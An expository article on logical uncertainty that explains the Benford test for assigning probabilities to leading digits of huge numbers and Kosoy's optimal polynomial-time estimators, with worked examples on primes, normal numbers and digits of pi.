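# Bounded-time probabilities for mathematical facts: the Benford test and optimal polynomial-time estimators

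## What does it mean to put a probability on a mathematical fact that is already settled?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth or falsity follows from facts already at hand, but which the reasoner has not worked out. For example, the digits of a thousand-digit number determine whether it is prime, but someone with one second to answer still has to guess, and some guesses have better grounds than others. Two papers from the mid-2010s propose standards for a good guess when computing time is short. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) sets a pass-or-fail test based on the leading digits of enormous numbers. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2016) defines the best probability estimate that a fast algorithm can give.

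Kosoy starts with a bet. Two friends see a car with the licence plate 7614829. One claims that the number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) and offers the other ten-to-one odds on its being prime. Neither can test a seven-digit number for primality in their head, so the friend offering the bet is only guessing. Should the other accept?

The prime number theorem gives a first estimate: near a large number N, roughly one whole number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Here ln N is about 15.85, which makes the chance about 0.0631. Some easy checks improve on that. The plate ends in 9, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it, and its digits add up to 37, so 3 does not divide it either. Half of all whole numbers are even and none of those except 2 is prime, so primes are twice as common among the odd numbers as among whole numbers at large. By the same reasoning, ruling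 out multiples of 3 multiplies the chance by 3/2, and ruling out multiples of 5 multiplies it by 5/4:

0.0631 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.237

The probability that 7614829 is prime is therefore about 24%. Kosoy rounds 0.0631 down to 0.06 and gets 22%. A ten-to-one bet breaks even at a chance of one in eleven, or about 9%, so the friend should accept. The friend then loses the bet, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

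Accepting the bet was still right, because about 24% of numbers of roughly this size that pass the same three checks are prime, and anyone who took the bet on every such plate would gain about 1.6 times the stake per bet on average. The estimate depends on how much arithmetic the bettor has done as well as on the number. Dividing by 7, 11 and 13 also leaves remainders, which raises the estimate to about 33%. After division by every prime up to 269, it is a little over 60%. It then falls to zero because the number is divisible by the next prime, 271.

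### Why ordinary probability allows only 0 or 1

Neither of the usual interpretations of probability allows the 24%. Frequentists define a probability as a long-run frequency, and 7614829 is prime either every time or never, so the probability is 0 or 1. Bayesians define it as a degree of confidence, but classical Bayesian theory allows doubt only when information is missing. As Kosoy points out, the number on the plate already contains all the information that determines the answer, so the probability must again be 0 or 1.

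Doubt about a coin under a cup is different. That is empirical uncertainty: thinking harder does not help, and lifting the cup does. With logical uncertainty there is no cup to lift, and more computation is the only remedy. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe the condition, in an abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), as that of a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but does not know what the program outputs. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where much of this work began.)

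The rules of probability forbid uncertainty about a settled mathematical fact, however probability is interpreted. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because in logic a true statement follows from any statement. By the rules of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the claim gets probability 0. The argument assumes what Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

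Several authors have suggested imposing the rule only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction but leaves open what the probability should be before the proof arrives, which is the only time anyone needs one. The classic betting argument for the probability rules does not help either. It rules out any set of beliefs that a bookmaker could exploit for a guaranteed profit (a "Dutch book"), but a bookmaker could do this just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner does not, as a friend with a table of factors could have done with the licence plate.

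### Which questions a bet can settle

Kosoy doubts that every mathematical statement has a meaningful probability of this kind. "7614829 is prime" very plausibly has one, because a direct test would settle a bet on it within a time that both bettors can calculate in advance.

How to settle a bet on "There are no odd perfect numbers" is much less clear. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and every known example is even. Whether an odd one exists was still an open problem in July 2026, when Mantovanelli (2026) worked on it in *Certified Minimal-Prime Branch Closures for Odd Perfect Numbers*; any such number would have to exceed 10^1500. In the same month, Ochem and Zelinsky (2026), in *On odd perfect numbers with exactly one even exponent greater than 2*, proved that an odd perfect number of one particular form would have to be divisible by 3^(23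 billion). Such results narrow the search but don't show when it will end. If an odd perfect number exists, finding it may take an immense time. If none exists, no direct check can ever confirm that, because it would have to cover infinitely many numbers. A proof might decide the bet, but nobody knows in advance whether one exists or how long it would take to find. Kosoy adds a more contentious worry, which is that bettors can accept a proof as final only if they are completely certain that its axioms are consistent, and the evidence for that is arguably only empirical.

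The continuum hypothesis poses an even worse problem. It is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute it.

Mathematicians still hold degrees of belief about open conjectures. Garrabrant and colleagues recall being tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. Kosoy's argument shows that a bet on such a belief may never pay out, which makes it hard to say what would count as getting the probability right, but it doesn't show that the belief is meaningless. Kosoy's answer is to work with whole families of questions instead of single sentences. The 2015 Benford paper assigns a probability to every sentence in the language of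 ZFC, but its test applies only to sentences that ZFC can prove or disprove.

### Why one question cannot be a test

Suppose someone claims to have written a good program for guessing whether numbers are prime, and demonstrates it on 7614829. The simplest program that gets this right ignores its input and prints "composite". A program with a stored list of answers does equally well on any finite set of numbers. As Kosoy notes, a programmer can always write finitely many answers into an algorithm without exceeding its time limit, so it makes little sense to ask which algorithm has the smallest error on each separate question.

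Giving a program unlimited time does not produce a useful standard either. Much earlier work let a program revise its probability for a sentence forever and took the limit as the answer. In remarks quoted in MIRI's *New paper*, Scott Garrabrant observes that any program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually give 1 or 0 to every sentence that has a proof or a disproof. It can therefore meet the standard on those sentences without guessing well beforehand. Testing its guesses requires asking harder questions as it gets more time, so that it can't work out the answers in the time it has.

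For these reasons, both proposals use an endless supply of questions, so that any stored list of answers eventually runs out, and judge performance in the limit. The Benford test takes an infinite sequence of sentences and checks whether the program's probabilities, each produced within a time bound, approach the right value. Kosoy's estimators are given a probability distribution over questions at each size and are judged by their average error on a random draw as the size grows.

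A test that considers only the limit guarantees nothing about any particular question, and a program that outputs nonsense for its first billion answers can still pass. A programmer can also pass by storing a single number if all the questions in the infinite sequence call for the same probability. Garrabrant and colleagues say that hard-coding is an easy way to pass their basic test. Their stronger version requires a single program to succeed on every sequence of a certain kind.

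### What counts as fast

This literature models a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time, according to a finite table of rules. Running time is the number of steps the machine takes, so it doesn't depend on any actual hardware. The size of an input is the number of symbols needed to write it, so 7614829 has size 7 in decimal and 23 in binary. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size. For example, if an algorithm takes n³ steps on an input of size n, doubling the input size multiplies the number of steps by eight.

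Testing whether a number is prime by dividing it by everything up to its square root takes more than polynomial time. A number of n binary digits has up to about 2^(n/2) candidate divisors, so every two extra digits double the work. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a primality test that always runs in polynomial time. The licence plate is therefore a better example of a computational limit in general than of a polynomial one. A pedestrian doing sums in their head can sensibly answer 24%, but a polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether the number is prime.

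P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP is the class in which a "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however long the certificate takes to find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one, and even among 1,000 users the number of possible groups has more than 260 digits.

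Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. If the two classes were equal, and an algorithm for solving NP problems were practical, exact answers would replace estimates for every question in NP. Fortnow also points out that the classes could differ even if existing software handles the problems people care about well. P is defined by the worst inputs of each size, while a forecaster usually cares about typical ones.

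Some algorithms receive advice, a string that they don't have to compute and that may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself. An algorithm without advice is called uniform. If there is only one yes-or-no question of each size, one bit of advice per size is enough to answer all of them, even if no program could compute the answers. Kosoy grants that algorithms with advice are not entirely realistic, and suggests thinking of the advice, when a program can compute it, as the result of a slow calculation done beforehand.

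Comparisons in the limit also need a definition of an error too small to matter. A quantity that depends on the size k is negligible if it still tends to zero after being multiplied by any fixed power of k. For example, 2^(−k) is negligible, but 1/k^100 is not. This definition suits polynomial time because a polynomial number of negligible errors adds up to a negligible total.

### How to score a forecast

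A forecaster is calibrated if, among the statements that receive probability p, a fraction of about p turn out to be true. A forecaster can achieve this with very little effort. If 30.1% of a long list of statements are true, which is the target proportion in the Benford test, someone who says 0.301 every time is calibrated, and so is someone who works out every answer and says 1 or 0 accordingly.

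Squared error, also known as the Brier score, separates the two. For each statement, take the forecast minus the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) and square the difference; then average over the list. Lower is better. If a fraction p of the statements are true and the forecast is always q, the average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term on the right is zero only when q equals p, so the best constant forecast is the true proportion. With p = 0.301, a forecast of 0.301 scores about 0.210 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Answering "false" every time is right more often than not, but it scores 0.301, which is worse than both. A forecaster who works out every answer scores 0.

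Suppose a quick check gives partial knowledge by splitting the list into two equal halves, one with 50.2% of its statements true and the other with 10%. A forecaster who runs the check and uses those figures scores about 0.170, while one who says 0.301 for every statement scores about 0.210. Both are calibrated, but the first has the better, lower score because that forecaster used the pattern the check found. If no check within the time limit can split the list this way, 0.301 is the best forecast available, even though every statement on the list is already true or false.

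A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is one of many proper rules for yes-or-no questions. Kosoy chooses it because it is the only one that stays proper when the forecast is the expected value of an arbitrary quantity, such as how many prime factors a number has.

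## What odds should a fast reasoner give on a distant digit of pi?

The statistician Leonard Savage discussed a bet of this kind in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), half a century before Kosoy's licence plate example. He had earlier given the theory its best-known axioms. To obey the theory in full, someone betting money on a remote digit of pi must first compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox but could not prove it.

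In 2010 Tsz-Wo Sze of Yahoo used 1,000 computers for 23 days to find that the two-quadrillionth binary digit of pi is 0. Suppose that, before this, a bettor could take either side of an even one-dollar bet on that digit. The bettor would break even on average by guessing and win a dollar by knowing the digit, so the computation would be worth at most a dollar.

Ian Hacking replied in the same issue of the journal with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, an early version of the proposal to hold people only to the implications they have noticed. He replaced logical possibility with possibility as far as the person knows. For someone who hasn't computed the digit, all ten values are possible and their probabilities must add up to 1. Giving each value 1/10 satisfies that rule, but so does giving 0.9 to the digit 7 and dividing the remaining 0.1 among the other digits.

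Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) requires a reasoner's probabilities to be coherent only within a limited collection of sentences, connected by the deductions the reasoner has the resources to make. Further deduction can change these probabilities. A bettor can therefore go from 1/10 to certainty after computing the digit, without having been irrational beforehand. Gaifman also sketched a way to assign probabilities to statements of pure arithmetic in this setting.

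Later authors used the theory of algorithms. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproven statements and examines arbitrage among traders with limited computing resources. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) assigns probabilities to all sentences of a formal language and refines them over time, often learning a pattern long before it could check the individual cases. For the digits of pi, the obvious pattern is how often each digit occurs.

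### Normal numbers

A number is simply normal in base 10 if each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of its expansion in the limit. It is normal in base 10 if every block of k digits has a limiting frequency of 10^(−k), so that 07 makes up one hundredth of all two-digit blocks and 777 one thousandth of all three-digit blocks. It is absolutely normal if it is normal in every whole-number base from 2 up. These terms follow *On Normality Preserving Operations* (Manai, 2026). The repeating decimal 0.01234567890123456789… is simply normal but not normal, because the block 11 never occurs.

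Émile Borel proved in 1909 that almost every real number is absolutely normal. If you pick a number between 0 and 1 by choosing each decimal digit independently and uniformly at random, then by the law of large numbers the block 07 has a limiting frequency of one hundredth with probability 1. Every other block, in every base, also has its expected frequency with probability 1. There are only countably many combinations of block and base, and countably many events of probability zero have a total probability of zero, so with probability 1 all the blocks have their expected frequencies in all bases. The proof doesn't identify a single normal number, and it doesn't apply to pi, which wasn't chosen at random.

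In 1853 William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, published a record 607 decimals of pi, as Samora (2026) recounts in *The Afterlife of Pi*. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed that only 44 of Shanks's 608 figures were sevens, where about 61 would be expected. Shanks's decimals are wrong from the 528th on, which explains part of the shortage, but most of it was real, since the correct expansion has only 50 sevens over the same stretch. Anyone who had concluded that pi avoids the digit 7 would still have predicted later digits badly, because the first thousand decimals contain 95 sevens.

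Much longer expansions look just as even. Yasumasa Kanada's group in Tokyo counted the digits in the first trillion decimals. The rarest is 0, with 99,999,485,134 occurrences, and the most common is 8, with 100,000,791,469. For a trillion random digits, the standard deviation of each count would be 300,000, so the count of 8s is about 2.6 standard deviations above the expected 100 billion. Across all ten counts, random digits would be at least this uneven about 9% of the time. In 2016, Peter Trueb analysed 22.4 trillion decimals, counting every block of one, two or three digits. All the frequencies were consistent with normality, in base 10 and in base 16. Record computations have since passed 300 trillion digits.

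### Has anyone proved that pi is normal?

As of autumn 2026, nobody had proved that pi is normal. In September of that year, Manai still described normality for the square root of 2, e and pi as "a formidable problem". The October 6 edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) includes Borel's conjecture that every irrational algebraic number is normal, which would cover the square root of 2. The explicit examples known to be normal are mostly numbers constructed to be normal. *Abelian-normal decimal expansions* (2026) contrasts these with "naturally occurring" constants such as pi and e, whose normality it calls a major open problem.

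Isaac showed in 2006 that the square root of any whole number that is not a perfect square would be simply normal in base 2 if a certain condition held. The condition was that the upper frequency of 1s in the binary expansion of a number's square root depends only on the tail of that number's own binary expansion. *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false* (Stephan, October 2026) disproves the condition with a computer-checked proof. The square root of 2 may still be normal, but Isaac's argument can't establish it.

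That autumn, OpenAI did prove that pi's irrationality exponent is 2, as Cook (2026) reports in *Irrationality exponent of π*. The exponent measures how closely fractions can approximate a number relative to the size of their denominators, and it is 2 for almost all real numbers. This result constrains pi's digits only weakly. If L zeros follow the Nth decimal of pi, then a fraction with denominator 10^N lies within 10^(−N−L) of pi. An exponent of 2 therefore means that, far enough out, L can't exceed N by more than a small proportion. That still allows a run of a billion zeros after the billionth decimal. Some numbers with exponent 2 have no sevens in their decimals.

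David Bailey and Richard Crandall proposed a more direct route in 2001. The natural logarithm of 2 is the easiest example. It equals the sum of 1/(n × 2^n) over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The calculation starts with x = 0, and step n doubles x, adds 1/n and discards the whole-number part. After n steps, x is within 1/n of the fractional part of 2^n × ln 2, if 0 and 1 are treated as the same point. Multiplying by 2^n moves the binary point n places to the right, so the next digit of ln 2 is 0 when this fractional part is in the first half of the interval from 0 to 1, the next two digits are 00 when it is in the first quarter, and so on. If the values of x spread evenly over the interval, every block of binary digits has the right frequency and ln 2 is normal in base 2.

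The Bailey–Crandall hypothesis covers recipes of this kind in which the multiplier is any whole number from 2 up and 1/n is replaced by a ratio of two polynomials in n, with the higher degree in the denominator. Under the hypothesis, the values either spread evenly or settle around finitely many points. They can settle only if the constant is rational, which ln 2 is not. Pi has a similar recipe with 16 as the multiplier, so the hypothesis would make pi normal in base 16 and hence in base 2. It would not resolve the question for pi's decimal digits, or for e or the square root of 2, for which no suitable recipe is known. A proof looks a long way off, but the hypothesis reduces a vague impression of randomness to a definite question about a simple process.

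### A normal number that anyone can predict

In 1933 David Champernowne, then a student at Cambridge, proved that the number made by writing the whole numbers in order,

0.123456789101112131415…,

is normal in base 10. Its digits pass every frequency test in the limit, and yet finding the Nth one takes only a little arithmetic. For the millionth digit, note that the one-digit numbers fill 9 places, the two-digit numbers 180, the three-digit numbers 2,700, the four-digit numbers 36,000 and the five-digit numbers 450,000. That makes 488,889 places and leaves 511,111. Dividing by 6 gives 85,185 complete six-digit numbers with one place left over. The millionth digit is therefore the first digit of 185,185, which is 1.

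The number of steps needed to find the Nth digit of Champernowne's number grows with the length of N, not with N itself, so even a reasoner with very little time should be certain of the digit. Someone who gives each possible digit probability 1/10 because the number is normal will lose bets to anyone who works out the digit by long division.

Claus-Peter Schnorr and Hermann Stimm proved in 1972 that a sequence is normal if and only if no finite-state gambler can increase its capital without limit by betting on the sequence's digits. The gambler reads the digits in order and, before each one, divides all of its capital among the possible values at fair odds. It has a fixed, finite number of internal states, and its current state determines the bet. The current state and the digit that comes up then determine the next state.

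Suppose 60% of the digits in a binary sequence are 1s. A gambler with a single state can put 60% of its capital on 1 and 40% on 0 every time. A correct bet pays double, so the capital grows by 20% after a 1 and shrinks by 20% after a 0. On average, it grows by about 2% per digit and doubles about every 34 digits. If half the digits are 1s, the same gambler loses about 2% per digit. A gambler with more states can exploit biased blocks. In a normal sequence, 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run after any state the gambler keeps returning to, so any persistently uneven bet loses money.

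These gamblers can't win in the long run on Champernowne's number because predicting its digits requires remembering all of the integer currently being written out, which eventually outgrows any fixed memory. A gambler whose memory can grow wins every bet.

Polynomial-time randomness is a stricter standard that takes account of this. The gambler may use any betting rule computable in time polynomial in the number of digits read so far, and the sequence counts as random if no such rule makes the gambler's money grow without limit. Every sequence that meets this standard is normal, since the allowed rules include every rule that a gambler with finitely many states can follow. Champernowne's number fails the standard. Pi also fails, whether or not it is normal, because a gambler who has read n digits of pi has enough time to compute the next one and bet everything on it.

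### How the right odds depend on the clock

In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a formula with the help of a computer search, and he published it with David Bailey and Peter Borwein in 1997:

π = the sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of 16^(−k) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)]

The Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula gives a distant base-16 digit of pi, which stands for four binary digits, without computing the earlier ones. Many people had assumed that finding a distant digit took about as much work as computing all the digits before it. To find the digit after position N, one multiplies the formula's sum by 16^N and keeps only the fractional part. In each term up to k = N, only the remainder of 16^(N−k) on division by 8k+1 (or 8k+4, 8k+5 or 8k+6) therefore matters. Repeated squaring finds that remainder with a number of multiplications roughly proportional to the number of digits in N. The later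 terms shrink so quickly that a few of them are usually enough.

For N = 1, the first two fractions in the k = 0 term become whole numbers and drop out. The other two leave −1/5 and −4/6, which add up to about −0.8667. The k = 1 term adds 0.1294, and the later terms add a total of 0.0027. The sum is −0.7345, so the fractional part is 0.2655. Multiplying by 16 gives 4.25, so the second base-16 digit of pi after the point is 4. The fifth to eighth binary digits are therefore 0100.

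The calculation has about N terms, so its running time is roughly proportional to N, apart from factors that grow with the number of digits in N. A reasoner with that much time should give the digit a probability of 0 or 1. The same is true in base 10. Nobody knows a comparable formula for that base, but standard methods can compute all of the first N decimals in a time not much longer than N. These methods need enough memory to hold all those decimals, while the formula needs hardly any.

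A reasoner whose time is polynomial in the length of N has far less time. Sze's position, two quadrillion, is only 51 digits long in binary. An algorithm limited to the cube of that length would have 51³ = 132,651 steps, while the formula has about 500 trillion terms at that position.

Adding up only some of the terms doesn't help either, as far as anyone knows, because each missing term can contribute any fraction between 0 and 1. In the licence plate example, by contrast, each division improved the odds a little. Unless there is a shortcut, the reasoner should assign probability 1/2 to each value of a binary digit and 1/10 to each value of a decimal digit until it has time for nearly the whole calculation.

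### What "no shortcut" would have to mean

Suppose someone draws N at random from all the numbers that are k binary digits long. For 1/2 to be the best forecast of the Nth binary digit of pi, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in k may guess the digit with an advantage over a coin flip that persists as k grows. Even a small advantage would allow a better forecast. If a fast algorithm is right with probability 1/2 + d, a forecaster who assigns that probability to its guess has an average squared error of 1/4 − d², compared with 1/4 for someone who always says 1/2. An algorithm that was right 51% of the time would lower the error from 0.25 to 0.2499. The digits of pi, though fully determined, would therefore have to be pseudorandom in at least this limited sense.

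Nobody knows how to prove that 1/2 is the best forecast. Because the 1995 formula needs so little memory, finding the Nth binary digit belongs to PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer with memory polynomial in the input size. If P were equal to PSPACE, some algorithm would compute the digit in time polynomial in the length of N. So a proof that 1/2 is the best forecast would also prove that P and PSPACE are different, which complexity theorists have long wanted to show. Proving that the two classes differ would not be enough to show that 1/2 is best, because the digits of pi could still be easy to compute, as Champernowne's are. The case for 1/2 is that nobody has found a shortcut, which is reasonable evidence but not overwhelming, given how recently the 1995 formula surprised people.

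Normality would supply only a small part of what is needed. If pi is simply normal in base 2, then about half of the k-digit positions N hold a 1 once k is large enough, and 1/2 is the best constant forecast. Normality doesn't rule out a better forecast that varies with N. It also doesn't determine how large k must be, so the first googol digits of a normal number can be far from evenly split between 0s and 1s.

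The choice of positions matters too. People who want a distant digit tend to pick a round number, such as the millionth or the trillionth. Suppose pi is normal in base 10, and replace its digits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and every later power of ten with sevens. This affects only 12 of the first trillion digits, and the affected share tends to zero, so the new number is normal too. But anyone who offers 1/10 on a 7 at those positions will lose every time. For the real pi, 1/10 is the right answer along the powers of ten only if no fast test can find a bias in that sequence of questions. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues make this kind of condition precise with their notion of an irreducible pattern.

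## What is the Benford test, and when is 30.1% the right answer?

In many collections of numbers, far more than one number in nine begins with a 1. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in tables of logarithms in 1881. Half a century later the physicist Frank Benford found it in twenty sets of data, among them the areas of rivers and the numbers in street addresses, as Cai, Hildebrand and Li recount in *A local Benford Law for a class of arithmetic sequences* (2018). Benford's law puts the share of numbers whose first digit is d at

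log10(1 + 1/d),

which is 30.1% for the digit 1, 17.6% for 2, and only 4.6% for 9. The Benford test applies the 30.1% to numbers so large that nobody can work out how they begin.

### Why 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1

Benford's law is a theorem for the powers of 3, though it is only an observation for street addresses. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.47712…, so 3^n equals 10 to the power 0.47712… × n. The whole-number part of that exponent determines how many digits 3^n has, and the fractional part determines what the digits are. Since 10^0 = 1 and 10^0.30103 ≈ 2, 3^n begins with a 1 when the fractional part is less than log10(2) ≈ 0.30103. It begins with d when the fractional part lies between log10(d) and log10(d+1), an interval of length log10(1 + 1/d).

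The law therefore holds if the fractional parts of n × log10(3) spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose someone walks round a circle of circumference 1 in steps of 0.47712…. The walker never lands on the same point twice, because that would make some power of 3 equal to a power of 10. Since the circle holds infinitely many landing points, some two of them are extremely close together, and the steps from one to the other add up to a tiny shift. Repeating that shift moves the walker round the circle in equal strides, so arcs of equal length receive nearly equal numbers of landings. Hermann Weyl proved the exact result, that the fractional parts of a number's multiples spread evenly if and only if the number is irrational. *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (Berger and Hill, 2019) uses this theorem to show that the powers of 2, 3 and 5 all obey the law.

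The first 20 powers of 3 begin with the digits

3, 9, 2, 8, 2, 7, 2, 6, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 3.

Six of them are 1s, and the law predicts 6.02. But the order is far from random. *Complexity of Leading Digit Sequences* (He, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2018) lists the first 50 powers, and a 1 appears at every other exponent from 9 to 21, then not again until 32. Raising the exponent by 2 multiplies the number by 9, which is nearly 10, so the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm falls by only 0.046 each time.

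The first digit is hardly more difficult to find when the exponent is large. A million times log10(3) is 477,121.2547…, and 0.2547 is below 0.30103, so 3^1,000,000 begins with a 1. Answering 30.1% to such a question is the same mistake as answering 1/10 for a digit of Champernowne's number. The totals can also be too regular for chance. *Leading Digits of Mersenne Numbers* (Cai, Faust and colleagues, 2017) reports that 301,029,995 of the first billion powers of 2 begin with a 1, which is within one of the predicted figure. A billion flips of a coin with a 30.1% chance of heads would typically miss that figure by about 14,500.

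### Numbers with too many arrows

To make the first digit hard to find, the test uses Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow stands for repeating the operation with one arrow fewer. Writing ↑^n for n arrows in a row, the rules are:

3↑^1 k = 3^k

3↑^n 1 = 3

3↑^n k = 3↑^(n−1) (3↑^n (k−1))

The numbers in the test are 3↑^n 3 for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With one arrow this is 3^3 = 27. With two it is 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. With three it is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

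Logarithms soon stop helping as such a tower grows. For four threes, the exponent is 7,625,597,484,987, and log10(3) to about 15 decimal places is enough to show that the number begins with a 1 and has 3,638,334,640,025 digits. Five threes would require more than 3.6 trillion decimal places of log10(3), which is conceivable, since people have computed pi much further. For six, the number of decimal places required would itself have 3.6 trillion digits. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of 3↑^3 3, and the later questions are harder still.

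### The test

The machine under test, M, receives the number N of a sentence in a fixed list of all the sentences in the language of ZFC, and outputs a probability M(N). Let s_n be the number of the sentence "The first digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 1." The machine passes the Benford test if

M(s_n) → log10(2) ≈ 0.30103 as n → ∞,

and if its running time on every input N is at most a constant times

R(N) = T(N) × N^4 × log T(N).

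Here T is any increasing function that lies between N and 3↑^k N for some fixed k. When T(N) = N, R(N) is N^5 log N. The upper bound allows enormous running times, but k stays fixed while the number of arrows in the questions grows, so direct calculation eventually takes too long for any choice of T. The extra factor N^4 log T(N) allows for the overhead of the learning algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues designed for the test.

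A program can pass by hard-coding log10(2), to more decimal places as N grows, but such a program also gives "1 + 1 = 3" a probability of about 30%. The designers want a machine that arrives at 30.1% "in a natural way", which is not a mathematical condition. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Benford Test*, the 2015 forum post that introduced the idea, also describes a "weak" test, in which the algorithm may use the fact that only its answers to the Benford questions will count, but says that the distinction is informal. The paper's stronger version avoids the problem, but it needs a definition of the sequences for which a constant probability is the right answer.

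### Irreducible patterns

A frequency of 30.1% is not enough, as the powers of 3 show. There must also be no quick way to pick out a subsequence with a different frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues call an infinite set S of sentence numbers an irreducible pattern with probability p if it meets three conditions:

- ZFC proves or disproves every sentence in S.
- Some program recognises the members N of S within time T(N).
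- Some constant c satisfies the inequality below for every testing program W and every m from 3 up.

A testing program reads N and has time T(N) in which to accept it. Take the first m members of S that W accepts, if there are that many, and let r(m, W) be the fraction of them that ZFC proves. Let k(W) be the length of W in bits. The inequality is

|r(m, W) − p| < c × k(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

The √m is the usual allowance for chance. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.301, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points after 100 flips and 0.46 percentage points after 10,000.

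The inequality has to hold for every m at once, however, and a run of coin flips that goes on forever will sooner or later stray by three standard deviations, then by four, and so on. The law of the iterated logarithm says how far. The share keeps returning to deviations of nearly √(2 log log m) standard deviations, and it exceeds that by any fixed percentage only finitely often. This limit is about 2.3 standard deviations at a million flips and still only 3.3 at 10^100. Without the factor √(log log m), real coin flips would fail the definition. (The double logarithm is also why m starts at 3, since log log 2 is negative.)

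The factor k(W) allows for the number of possible tests. Some programs happen to select only true sentences, for instance because their code contains a list of true ones. But a list of m sentence numbers takes at least about m bits, and for a program that long the right-hand side is too large for the inequality to fail. Shorter programs can also deviate by chance. Among the roughly 2^k programs of k bits, the largest deviation would be something like √k standard deviations, so a factor of k is more than enough.

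The sentences "3^n begins with a 1" don't meet the definition. A program W can compute the first digit with logarithms and accept n if the digit is 1. Every sentence it accepts is true, so r(m, W) is 1 for every m and the deviation stays at 0.699. If W is 1,000 bits long and c is 1, the right-hand side falls below 0.699 before W has accepted six million sentences, and a larger c only delays this.

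### Why coin flips qualify

Garrabrant and colleagues check their definition on a hypothetical case in which chance replaces proof. For each N in S, an independent toss of a coin with probability p of heads decides whether the corresponding sentence counts as provable. By their Proposition 3.2, S is then almost surely (with probability 1) an irreducible pattern with probability p.

The proof starts with a single program W, which selects sentences independently of the flips, so the selected flips behave like any others. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the deviation divided by √(log log m)/√m has a finite maximum over all m. So for any small ε, there is a level that this ratio exceeds with probability at most ε.

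To reach slightly more than twice that level, the flips must first exceed the level and then deviate by the same amount again, counting from that point. The chance of both is at most ε². Each further doubling squares this bound, so the chance of reaching about 2^j times the level is at most ε^(2^j).

Fewer than 4^(2^j) programs are at least 2^j but less than 2^(j+1) bits long, and the factor k(W) makes the allowance for each of these at least 2^j times the basic one. The chance that any of them breaks the inequality is therefore at most (4ε)^(2^j). With ε = 0.01, summing over all j ≥ 0 gives 0.04 + 0.0016 + … ≈ 0.042. A smaller ε, which requires a larger c, brings the total as close to zero as one likes, so with probability 1 some c works for all programs together.

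### The generalized test

A machine passes the generalized Benford test if, for every irreducible pattern S, its probabilities M(N) tend to that pattern's p as N runs through S. The time limit is the same as before. The machine receives only the number of a sentence, not the patterns that the sentence belongs to.

Printing 0.30103 every time no longer works, because some irreducible patterns have other probabilities. If we put two negation signs in front of a provable sentence, then four, then six, and so on, all the resulting sentences are provable, so they form an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The same construction on a disprovable sentence gives a pattern with probability 0.

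These requirements can't conflict. If two irreducible patterns share infinitely many sentences, the program that recognises one pattern can serve as a testing program for the other. The frequency of provable sentences in the overlap must then tend to both patterns' probabilities, so the two probabilities are equal.

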